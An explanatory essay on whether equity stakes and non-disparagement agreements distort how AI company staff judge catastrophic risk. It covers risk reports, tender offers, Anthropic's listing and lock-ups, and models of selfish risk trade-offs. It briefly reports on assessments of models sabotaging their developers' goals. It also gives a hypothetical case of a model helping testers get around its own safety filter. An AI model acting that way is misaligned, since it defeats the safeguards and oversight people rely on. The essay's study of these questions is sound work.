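# Equity stakes, non-disparagement agreements and how AI company staff judge catastrophic risk

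## Why might money distort how AI company staff judge risk?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems. Leaders and staff at these companies have warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm as severe as a threat to human survival or a breakdown of global order. Nobody can directly measure how likely that is, so governments, journalists and the public rely on the judgment of people who work closely with the systems. Most of those people own shares, options or similar claims on the company they are judging, and some have promised in writing not to criticise it.

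An employee who concludes that a new model is dangerous usually also thinks the company should delay it, spend more on safeguards or accept regulation. Any of these could lower the value of the employee's equity. The employee therefore has a financial reason to judge the risk to be lower, or to keep a harsh judgment private, though plenty of people act against their financial interest.

### Who makes the judgments

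A risk estimate is a person's judgment, in numbers or words, of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The most formal ones appear in company risk reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, the company publishes such a report every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risk and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and one designated officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or release. The board normally learns of the decision afterwards, and its approval is needed only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that the company's models add little to the risk other developers already create.

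In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger from misalignment, a model's tendency to act in ways its developers did not intend. They rated the risk that a model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as very low, though not fully negligible. Four named employees wrote the report, two more reviewed it, and it also received an independent review.

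An AI company's judgment of risk sometimes depends on a survey of a few employees. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers (answers whose confidence matches how often they prove right) from such surveys. METR still agreed that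 the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Staff also speak to the public. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Researchers also sometimes ask staff for a single number, such as the probability that AI leads to human extinction. Staff have almost nothing to check such an estimate against, so their wishes and fears can influence it a good deal.

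### Why outsiders have to take their word

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from thirteen current and former AI company employees, says that the companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how large the various risks are. At the time, the companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and no duty to share it with anyone else. The signers argued that without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.

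Companies have since published more, but an outside reader still sees less than an insider. Anthropic may redact the public version of a risk report, while at least 200 employees receive the full text. The company commits to an outside review of the full text if the report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the redactions would keep a public reader from judging its conclusion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, can also request a review. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the company's August 2026 report claim by claim. He credited Anthropic with revealing alarming things it had no obligation to reveal, but found several of its claims hard to evaluate from outside. He also noted that the Trust had not asked for a review.

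Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers treat money as a possible source of bias. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have a family member, romantic partner or housemate at the company. The policy sets no such condition for the in-house experts who draft the report, and it would be hard to set one for people whom the company pays partly in equity. Delaware's attorney general secured a related term when OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025. OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security questions, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. These rules show that a company and a regulator took the possibility of bias seriously, but not that money has bent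 anyone's judgment.

### How staff come to own part of the company

Equity is part-ownership of a company. Staff may hold it as shares or as stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Suppose an employee holds options on 1,000 shares at $10 each. If the share price rises to $50, the employee can pay $10,000 for shares worth $50,000. If the price stays below $10, the employee gains nothing by using the options.

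Companies usually grant equity on a vesting schedule, under which the employee gradually gains ownership of it. The schedule usually starts with a cliff, an opening period in which nothing vests. According to *Commonly Considered Option Program Enhancements* (2023), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, the purpose is to make sure that people stay long enough to help the company grow. The most common arrangement, described in Holloway's *Vesting and Cliffs* (2022), is four years with a one-year cliff. An employee who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. At twelve months a quarter of the grant vests, and another forty-eighth vests each month after that, so someone who leaves after three years keeps 75 per cent.

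Leaving can be costly even for employees whose options have vested. Many companies give them only 90 days after they leave to buy the shares, so they have to find the purchase price, and perhaps money for tax, in that time. Any options they haven't exercised by then expire.

For some years, OpenAI used its own form of equity compensation, the profit participation unit (PPU). Sherwood News reports that staff received PPUs instead of options and restricted stock units (promises to deliver shares once they vest). Victor and Woo, in *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, called PPUs essentially rights to OpenAI's future profits. Transformer reports that under the 2025 restructuring, employees hold regular equity, which grows in proportion to the company's value and has no cap on returns.

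This wealth can be large on paper but hard to spend. A private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and the company often has the right to buy them before anyone else can. Staff therefore wait for a tender offer, a sale in which investors or the company buy their shares at a set price during a limited period. Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reports that private AI companies hold such sales frequently. A stock market listing gives staff a broader opportunity to sell, though usually after a lock-up, a period (often 180 days) when insiders may sell only some of their shares or none. Until employees can sell, their wealth remains tied to the company's fortunes, including its reputation for safety.

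Forfeiture is the loss of equity under a term of the contract. People who leave early expect to lose their unvested equity, but losing vested equity is much harsher. According to a description that Willison (2024) quoted, leavers who refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers could lose all their vested equity.

### Keeping secrets and withholding criticism

Companies often present non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and non-disparagement clauses together, and people confuse them. Someone who signs an NDA promises not to reveal confidential information, while a non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even with true statements or public information.

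In a hypothetical case, an engineer named Priya leaves a company called Northlight. In her last month there, she saw confidential test results in which a Northlight model helped testers get around its own safety filter. She has also read Northlight's public safety policy and thinks it is reckless.

If Priya has signed only an NDA, she can write a newspaper article that quotes the public policy and calls it reckless, but she must leave out the test. If she has signed only a non-disparagement clause, she cannot write the article, even though every fact in it is public and she sincerely holds the opinion. That clause alone would not stop her from telling a conference how many chips Northlight used to train its model, because sharing the number reveals a secret but doesn't criticize the company. Trade secret law might still stop her. Publishing the test results would probably break either agreement,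 because they are both secret and damaging.

American federal law makes much the same distinction. In U.S. Congress' *Speak Out Act* (2022), a nondisclosure clause covers disclosing or discussing certain conduct or information, while a nondisparagement clause covers making "a negative statement about another party" on matters related to the agreement or dispute. The Act limits enforcement of both, but only in disputes over sexual harassment and sexual assault, so it would not help Priya. Hilton and colleagues made the same distinction when they asked AI companies to end bans on risk-related criticism and threats against vested benefits, while accepting that companies may protect trade secrets.

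### Shift and silence

Suppose that two of Priya's former colleagues, Anna and Ben, both tell a journalist that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent. Anna believes her answer. Without her shares, she would have thought the chance was 10 per cent, but over several years of hoping that the company would do well, she has come to find the reassuring arguments more convincing. Ben believes the chance is 10 per cent but says 2 because he is afraid of what he might lose by giving a higher number.

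Anna's case is a shift, meaning that a financial stake has changed what a person believes about the risk. Ben's is silence, meaning that a person withholds or softens a belief for fear of loss. Both give the journalist the same number, but to a close friend, or in a survey they trusted to be anonymous, Anna would say 2 per cent and Ben would say 10 per cent. If Northlight credibly released its staff from every clause and threat, Ben might speak up, but Anna's answer would stay the same.

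Selling the shares is a less clear test. Ben may feel freer after he sells. Anna may or may not revise her view, since a belief that someone has defended for years can easily outlast the motive that helped form it. An unchanged estimate after a sale is therefore weak evidence that the stake never mattered.

The two effects also do damage in different places. If staff are mostly silenced, the public is misled, but a company's internal discussions may still be sound. If their beliefs have shifted, staff will also repeat the error in good faith in the internal risk report, and an anonymous reporting channel won't catch it. Mowshowitz warned of something like this when he said people should expect rationalisations as companies rush to release models. He was predicting how people behave under pressure, though, and did not measure it.

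Real cases are less clear-cut than Anna's and Ben's. Someone who repeats a softened risk estimate in meeting after meeting may end up believing it. Someone else may never open the worrying test results, and so keep a low estimate without arguing themselves into it. An employee who keeps a secret because they think the company is entitled to it has not fallen silent in the sense used here, because they are not acting out of fear of loss.

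### Other reasons for a gap between insiders and outsiders

If AI company staff gave lower risk estimates than outside experts, that alone would not show that money was the cause. People who doubt the danger may be more likely to take the job, and people who grow alarmed may be more likely to quit. Selection can also raise staff estimates, since some people join an AI company because they think the technology is dangerous and want to make it safer. Comparing employees who hold a lot of equity with those who hold little does not solve the problem, because optimism may have led some to stay longer or choose shares over salary. Tracking the same people's estimates before and after a change in their equity that they did not choose would provide better evidence.

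It is just as hard to attribute fear to equity, since staff can also lose jobs, friendships and future employers. All four signers of the 2024 letter who then worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two who had already left. Those two no longer had an OpenAI job to lose, but they could have feared for their equity, their careers or their friendships. Hilton and colleagues wrote only of "various forms of retaliation". Many more people signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later, which suggests that staff can speak about AI risk in general, at least in a group. However, it asked the government for tools, which is a milder act than accusing one's own employer.

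Insiders may also be right about the risk. They may know of safeguards that nobody outside has seen, which would properly lower their estimates, and they see new abilities before the public does, which could raise them. METR's agreement with Anthropic's "very low" rating illustrates that a conclusion can be correct even when the people who reached it had a stake in it and supported it badly. Companies also sometimes raise their ratings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low. Mowshowitz rejected some of the claims behind the new rating, and wrote that even if he accepted them all, he would be too uncertain to rate the risk any lower than "low". Staff with a stake can evidently raise a rating against their financial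 interest, but one such change doesn't show whether assessors without a stake would have made it sooner.

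## How much equity do staff hold, and when can they sell it?

The size of staff stakes, and the chances to sell them, vary widely among the leading AI companies. OpenAI is still private, so its employees mostly sell when the company arranges a sale. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, but a lock-up still prevents its staff from selling most of theirs. Google DeepMind and xAI belong to larger listed companies, so the value of a stake depends on much more than AI.

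### OpenAI

OpenAI has let staff sell shares through a series of tender offers, and the amounts have grown quickly. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, valuing the company at $157 billion. *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024) reports that nobody could sell more than $10 million, and that sellers must have received their equity more than two years earlier. SoftBank would buy only $1.6 billion of the $2 billion on offer, so OpenAI guaranteed current employees the full $10 million each but former employees only $2 million. These terms were still better for former employees than earlier rules, which had made it harder for them to take part and had penalised those who joined a competitor. OpenAI had also warned some former employees that it could shut them out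 of sales altogether.

By October 2025 the cap had tripled to $30 million. American Bazaar (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that around 600 people sold $6.6 billion of shares that month, at a valuation of $500 billion. The average seller received about $11 million, and up to 75 people sold the maximum. If all 75 reached the cap, they received about a third of the money, and the other sellers averaged a little over $8 million.

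These figures cover only the stock people sold, and their remaining stakes can be far larger. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, disclosed during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he held stock worth about $30 billion, a thousand times the cap.

OpenAI makes staff wait two years before they can sell equity, so the October 2025 sale was one of the first open to people who joined after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The waiting period is separate from vesting. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped the vesting cliff for new hires, which is the minimum time they must work before any equity vests, after shortening it from twelve months to six earlier that year. Someone who leaves after four months can now keep a little equity, but still has to wait for a chance to sell it.

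The next large sale came in August 2026, when OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff. The buyback valued the company at $852 billion, the same as its funding round that March, according to 金融界's Chinese news report *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI had invited outside investors to buy the shares in earlier sales, but this time it used its own money, as 赵 reported in *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口*. Javier Avalos, who runs the private-market data firm Caplight, said that OpenAI staff had owned fully vested shares for some time, and that a company at this stage is under pressure to help its staff sell their shares.

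A stock market listing would relieve that pressure. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, and by November Reuters was reporting that it might list as early as 2027. Some staff have also sold shares in separate private deals.

### Anthropic

In February 2026 Anthropic was preparing a tender offer that would let some employees sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock, but staff sold less than that. One possible explanation, which 金融界 attributes to the technology news site The Information, is that some employees expected a better price after the listing.

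If so, they were right. By the end of its first day of trading, the company was worth more than three times $350 billion, though it had issued new shares, so the gain on each share was smaller. Their decision to keep their shares is poor evidence of how they judged catastrophic risk, because someone who thought AI very dangerous could also have expected the price to rise.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for the listing. They opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, but had fallen to $81.91 by 24 November. Press reports differ on what the company was worth on the first day. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) gives $1.27 trillion at the close, while *Anthropic IPO Turns Over 5,000 Employees Into Millionaires* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives nearly $1.8 trillion.

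MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) cites a total of about 13.4 billion shares after the offering, based on the prospectus, the document that describes a company and its shares to investors. At $97.17 each, those shares were worth about $1.3 trillion. The higher valuation may use a share price from earlier in the day, or may include shares that do not exist yet, such as those staff will receive when they exercise their options.

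The founders were the only existing holders who sold shares in the offering. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that each of the seven sold 3,378,378 shares, for about $280 million. The total, 23,648,646 shares, is exactly the number that Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus, lists for all selling shareholders. Each founder kept about 237 million shares, which were worth about $19 billion on 24 November, after four trading sessions. That was about $7 billion less than at the opening trade.

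Other staff could sell a limited number of shares on the open market from the first day. Current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers who were not founders could together sell up to 315 million shares, 10 per cent of what they held under the lock-up. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $26 billion. Outsiders cannot tell how many the group sold, because ordinary employees do not have to report their trades.

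The lock-up on the remaining shares ends in stages. The main dates, as Novaknown, MarketWatch and The Queenslander's *Anthropic float a windfall for staff with stock options* (2026) give them, are these:

| Date | Who can sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Staff other than founders, and former staff | Up to 10 per cent of their holdings |
| Four dates from 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Larger holders | Up to about 1.3 billion shares in all |
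| Just after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results | Staff other than founders | Up to another 35 per cent |
| About 180 days after the listing | Founders | 29 per cent of their shares |
| In stages after later earnings reports | All remaining holders | The rest |

In early December 2026, staff other than the founders still have at least nine-tenths of their combined holdings locked up. More than half will stay locked up for a further period after the 2026 results.

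Staff may also have little say over when they sell. In July 2026 Mehraj of Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic was considering preset trading plans, known as 10b5-1 plans, for all employees and was still discussing the idea with its advisers. These plans fix the timing, amount and price of sales in advance, which helps avoid suspicion of insider trading. Public companies typically use them only for top executives and certain finance and legal staff, while most other employees can sell during set periods after each earnings report. A preset plan might allow sales outside those periods, but it would give employees less freedom to choose when and how much to sell. If Anthropic adopted the plans, an employee who had decided to sell everything might have to keep some shares for months.

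Some of the people who oversee Anthropic also own shares. Chris Liddell, a director, bought 60,240 shares at the offering price, for about $5 million. The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can choose a majority of the board, are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Employees other than the founders also receive Class E stock, which lets them vote on a few matters but carries no economic rights.

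### What an average Anthropic employee holds

The final prospectus contains enough information to calculate an average holding. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) takes two totals from it: 1,774,342,693 shares that staff can buy with options, and 1,026,660,010 restricted stock units. Cameron, working from an earlier version of the filing, rounds the options to 1.8 billion and gives more than 1.1 billion for other forms of equity. With the final figures and the offering price, the calculation is:

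- 1,774,342,693 + 1,026,660,010 = 2,801,002,703 shares
- 2,801,002,703 × $83 = about $232.5 billion
- $232.5 billion ÷ 5,300 employees = about $43.9 million each

Exercising the options would cost an average of $2.91 a share, or about $5.2 billion in all, and subtracting this lowers the mean to about $42.9 million before tax. The market price affects the mean far more. Without subtracting the exercise cost, the mean is about $59 million per employee at the first public trade of $111.50 and about $43 million at the close on 24 November.

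The mean is a poor guide to what any one person owns, partly because much of the equity has not vested. The restricted stock units in the calculation make up more than a third of the total, and none had met their service condition by 19 November. Some of the options had not vested either. Option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to a Reuters report carried by The Queenslander. Dividing the vested gains by 5,300 employees gives about $13.8 million per employee, though this uses a lower share price than the one in the listing.

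The calculation also assigns every option to a current employee, although former employees may hold some. Excluding former employees' options would lower the mean. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) likewise described the $232 billion as a windfall for the company's roughly 5,300 employees.

The total also leaves out shares that staff already own outright, such as those from options they have exercised, so in this respect it understates their holdings. If the first-day limit of 315 million shares was 10 per cent of the group's locked holdings, those holdings totalled about 3.15 billion, roughly 350 million more than the options and units combined. Most of the difference is probably shares that current and former staff, consultants and directors already own.

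The largest distortion comes from when people joined. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so at least four in five of its current staff arrived in 2025 or later. The earliest employees received options when the company was worth very little. Options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of 52 cents. Andrew Benson, chief executive of Hill, a San Francisco marketplace for shares in private companies, said that a very junior early employee should do better than someone who joined in a very senior role just before the listing.

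Suppose one early engineer holds $400 million and nine recent recruits hold $4.4 million each. The mean holding is then about $44 million, ten times what each recruit holds.

Anthropic's filing does not show how equity is divided among its staff, so the published counts of Anthropic millionaires are estimates from models. Hill estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Cameron also cites Hill's estimates that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million each and that nearly all employees are millionaires. If these estimates are roughly right, the median employee holds around $10 million, less than a quarter of the mean, and the top 598 would together own at least about $60 billion.

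A typical stake may therefore be much smaller than the headlines suggest and still be worth more than most people earn in a lifetime. The distribution also matters for judging whose views money could affect, because two colleagues who work on the same risk report may have very different amounts at stake, depending on the year each was hired.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and its staff receive Alphabet shares. These trade on a stock exchange, so employees don't need to wait for a tender offer or a listing to sell their vested shares. Because Alphabet also earns money from search advertising, YouTube, cloud computing and other businesses, bad news about a single AI model would usually lower its share price less than similar news would lower that of a company that sells little except AI.

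Suppose a safety problem halves the value of a company's AI business. The company's shares would fall by about 10 per cent if that business made up a fifth of the company's value, and by half if it made up the whole. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose about $200,000 in the first case and $1 million in the second.

Alphabet shareholders also have an interest in one of DeepMind's main rivals. *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026) reports that Google owns about 14 per cent of Anthropic, a stake worth roughly $180 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. Alphabet's shares rose 4.1 per cent before the market opened that day, though the wider market was also rising. A DeepMind researcher's Alphabet shares may therefore gain when either company does well, and a setback for the whole AI industry could hurt both companies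 at once.

xAI, Musk's AI company, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Staff at xAI who own SpaceX shares have a stake in rocket launches and satellite internet as well as in AI. They depend less on a single AI business than Anthropic's staff do, but SpaceX has its own risks, and a failed rocket could cost an AI researcher money.

The two listings also followed different rules. The Information reported in *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* that Anthropic was planning to let existing shareholders sell in its offering and was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Many of the SpaceX employees who became millionaires through the listing had worked there for more than a decade, while Anthropic was five years old when it listed.

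## What does a stake give an employee reason to do?

An employee who warns the public about their company's AI can lose money in two ways. The warning may lower the share price, which would reduce the value of all their equity. They may also lose their job, and with it any equity that has not vested.

### The price of a warning

Suppose an employee has $10 million in vested equity and $10 million unvested. If their warning cuts the company's value by 1 per cent, they lose $200,000 on paper. If the company fires them, or they resign to speak freely, they lose the unvested $10 million, fifty times as much.

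Write E for all the employee's equity, U for the unvested part, s for the fraction by which the warning lowers the share price, and q for the chance that it costs them the job. Their expected loss is roughly:

sE + qU

With s at 1 per cent, the two terms are equal when q is 2 per cent. One person's warning would rarely move the price that much. At Anthropic, a 1 per cent fall would cut the company's value by more than $10 billion. For most employees with a lot of unvested equity, then, the risk of losing the job matters more than the risk of a fall in the share price, unless they are almost certain of keeping the job.

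Companies are open about both effects. *Executive compensation*, the law firm Cooley's sample text for companies preparing a stock market listing, says that equity awards help align executives' interests with those of stockholders and are an important tool for retaining executives and other employees.

The pressure changes as equity vests and the employee sells it:

| What the employee has | Loss if the price falls 1 per cent | Equity lost with the job |
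|---|---|---|
| $10 million vested, $10 million unvested | $200,000 | $10 million |
| $10 million in cash from sales, $10 million unvested | $100,000 | $10 million |
| $20 million vested, none sold | $200,000 | None |
| $20 million in cash from sales | None | None |

Selling equity protects an employee against a fall in its price, and vesting lets them keep it if they lose the job. New grants expose them to both risks again. A contract that lets the company take back vested equity, as OpenAI threatened to do in its exit papers, would put the whole $20 million in the third row at risk.

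A rising share price makes leaving more expensive. Someone who receives a four-year grant worth $4 million still has half of it unvested after two years. If the share price has risen fivefold by then, that half is worth $10 million.

An equity stake gives an employee a reason to keep quiet about the danger, but hardly any reason to believe it is small, because a private belief does not move the share price or get anyone fired. A shareholder may even profit from an accurate view, since it helps them decide when to sell. If money does change beliefs, the cause is probably psychological. People are more comfortable building something every day if they think it is safe, and they can reassure others more easily if they believe what they are saying. Only experiments can show how strong that effect is.

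### How much extra danger would a selfish shareholder accept?

Shares are worth nothing to someone who dies in a catastrophe, so even a purely selfish shareholder has a reason to want the company to be careful. A short calculation shows how strong that reason is.

Let p be the chance of a fatal catastrophe, V the value of the person's shares, and L the value they place on their own survival, in dollars. If the company carries on as planned, their expected payoff is:

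(1 − p)(V + L)

Now the company considers going faster, which would raise the value of the shares by dV and the risk by dp. The expected payoff becomes:

(1 − p − dp)(V + dV + L)

The shareholder is better off with the faster plan as long as the second amount is larger. When dV is small compared with V + L, that is true for any added risk up to about:

dp = (1 − p)dV ÷ (V + L)

With p at 10 per cent, V at $10 million, L at $12 million and dV at $1 million, the acceptable increase in risk is 0.9 × 1 ÷ 22, or about 4 percentage points. This person would accept an increase in their own risk of death from 10 to about 14 per cent in return for a 10 per cent rise in the value of their shares.

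The figure for L comes from the way governments value safety. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) uses that value for 2025, and $12.5 million for 2022. Raising L to $14.2 million lowers the acceptable risk only slightly, to 3.7 points.

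Such values describe small risks, so applying them to a 4-point risk of death is questionable. The formula also treats a catastrophe as certain death for the shareholder. If an accident ruined the company but spared the shareholder, they would lose V but not L, so they would accept a higher risk of such an accident, about 8 points with the same numbers. Equity gives staff a reason to prevent accidents that would ruin the company, but the most they can lose financially is the value of their shares, however many other people the accident harms.

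The formula's largest omission is this harm to others, who would number about eight billion in a catastrophe that threatened human survival. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. At that rate, 4 extra percentage points of risk harm each bystander by about $400,000, so the harm to just three bystanders is greater than the shareholder's $1 million gain.

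Economists often contrast a selfish person with an imaginary planner who weighs everyone's welfare. The planner modelled in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) would give up 70 per cent or more of yearly consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. In most of the scenarios Jones modelled in 2025, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if people alive today care nothing about future generations.

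AI could also help employees live longer, whether or not they own shares. According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, Jones found that if AI halved death rates, the extinction risk that people would accept could rise from 4 per cent to 25 per cent or more. An employee who seems strangely relaxed about the danger may therefore have a selfish motive unrelated to equity.

### Would anyone really trade survival for money?

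Many people find the 4-point answer absurd and would refuse the trade at any price. Some evidence suggests that they mean it. *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016) discusses an experiment that offered people about $220,000 to take a pill with a one in a billion chance of killing them. If every dollar matters equally to a person, refusing the pill implies that they value their life at more than $220 trillion. With L that high, our shareholder would accept an added risk of only about four in a billion. According to the paper, though, this inference is doubtful because a person might refuse simply out of aversion to risk.

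Even a very high value of L would not make a selfish employee speak up, because the formula describes someone who can choose how fast the company goes, and hardly any employee can. Suppose the earlier employee with $20 million in equity thinks a warning has a one in a thousand chance of persuading the company to avoid 4 percentage points of risk. If they are purely selfish and L is $12 million, that chance is worth 0.001 × 0.04 × $32 million, or $1,280 to them. If the warning also carries a 10 per cent chance of losing the job, its expected cost is $1 million. They could be badly frightened and still keep quiet, because the warning would probably not change what the company does and could damage their career.

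An employee may expect the company to go ahead whatever they do, and decide that they might as well keep the shares. They would not be knowingly trading their survival for money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar point about whole societies in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that AI is "such a glittering prize" that human civilisation finds it very hard to restrain it at all.

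The financial pressure weakens as people become more alarmed. Someone who sees a 50 per cent chance of a fatal catastrophe before their equity vests should value $10 million of unvested equity at $5 million at most. But money they can spend before the catastrophe keeps its value, so a pessimist who already has sellable shares might want to sell them soon and spend the money.

### Are rich employees free to speak?

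A person with $50 million in the bank can afford to lose a job. If wealth frees people to speak out, the very large stakes at AI companies might do less harm than smaller ones would.

The simple formula gives the opposite result, because if going faster raises the share price by 10 per cent, people who own more shares gain more. With p at 10 per cent and L at $12 million as before, someone with $1 million in shares would accept about 0.7 percentage points of added risk, compared with about 4 points for someone with $10 million and about 8 points for someone with $100 million.

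These numbers are based on the assumption that the hundredth million is as useful as the first, which is unrealistic for money that people spend on themselves. Jones (2023) allowed for this in *The A.I. Dilemma* when he asked how long a society should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. In one version of his model, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. In the other, the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, and well-being can't rise above a ceiling.

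If the AI carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year, people in the first version would run it for 40 years. Their consumption would grow 55-fold, and they would accept a one in three chance of extinction over that time. People in the version with a ceiling would stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4 per cent chance. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, neither group would run the AI at all. Jones made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works.

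In both versions, the value of a year of life rises faster than consumption does. According to a summary of a talk Jones gave to the online seminar Markus Academy (2023), people who already consume enough might therefore refuse to bear any risk from AI.

Jones's formulas can also be applied to one person. Someone with average American consumption would accept roughly a 1.5 per cent chance of death for a 10 per cent rise in consumption, in either version. Someone who consumes ten times as much would accept about 1.1 per cent in the first version and only about 0.13 per cent in the version with a ceiling. So wealth probably weakens the temptation for people who want money mainly for comfort. It may weaken it much less for people who want money for status, to start companies or to give away, because they can always use more.

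The argument is also stronger for cash than for equity that staff have not yet sold. Most Anthropic staff still have most of their shares locked up, and a highly paid employee may have more unvested equity to lose than a junior one. Some people leave anyway. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

### Does pledging shares to charity remove the conflict?

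Amodei wrote in the same essay, published in January 2026, that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 per cent of their wealth. He added that staff had separately pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to matching their donations. If the money will go to charity, an employee seems to have much less reason to protect the share price.

The founders' pledges are not legally binding, and Anthropic's share prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). They cover 80 per cent of the founders' "personal equity in Anthropic", according to the prospectus (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The founders have not decided when they will give, how much they will give at a time, or who will receive it. At the offering price of $83 a share, the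 pledges were worth $112 billion (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

A founder who keeps the promise will still be extremely rich. Each founder's remaining shares were worth about $19 billion on 24 November, and the fifth left after the donation would be worth nearly $4 billion. A 10 per cent fall in the price would cost the founder almost $400 million of that.

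Anthropic's founders could give shares away without losing control. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, a company that the founders own together holds a special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters and no economic rights. Sataua reports that a founder could give away 98 per cent of their ordinary shares and still help to decide how to cast those votes. A founder who gave that much away would keep a say in the company with little money at stake.

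Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by a longer-serving employee, and one for each one pledged by a newer employee. The news site TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares. If both estimates are right, about two-thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher match.

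When a company matches the shares an employee pledges to charity, the employee's causes depend more on the share price. An employee who keeps 100,000 shares loses $1 million if the price falls by $10. If the employee pledges those shares and the company adds three for each, the charities are due to receive 400,000 shares, and the same fall costs them $4 million. Someone who cares about malaria or animal welfare as much as about their own comfort then has four times as much reason to want a high price. They may also be slower to notice this motive, because wanting money for malaria nets doesn't feel greedy.

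The company's charitable plan adds to this. In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund with 5 per cent of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises 50 per cent above a set baseline. A higher share price therefore makes the fund's shares more valuable and can also increase their number. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the staff pledges and the matching shares were together worth about $156 billion at roughly $95 a share. A few days later the stock closed at $87.64, and Canelakes, using the same method, put the total $12 billion lower.

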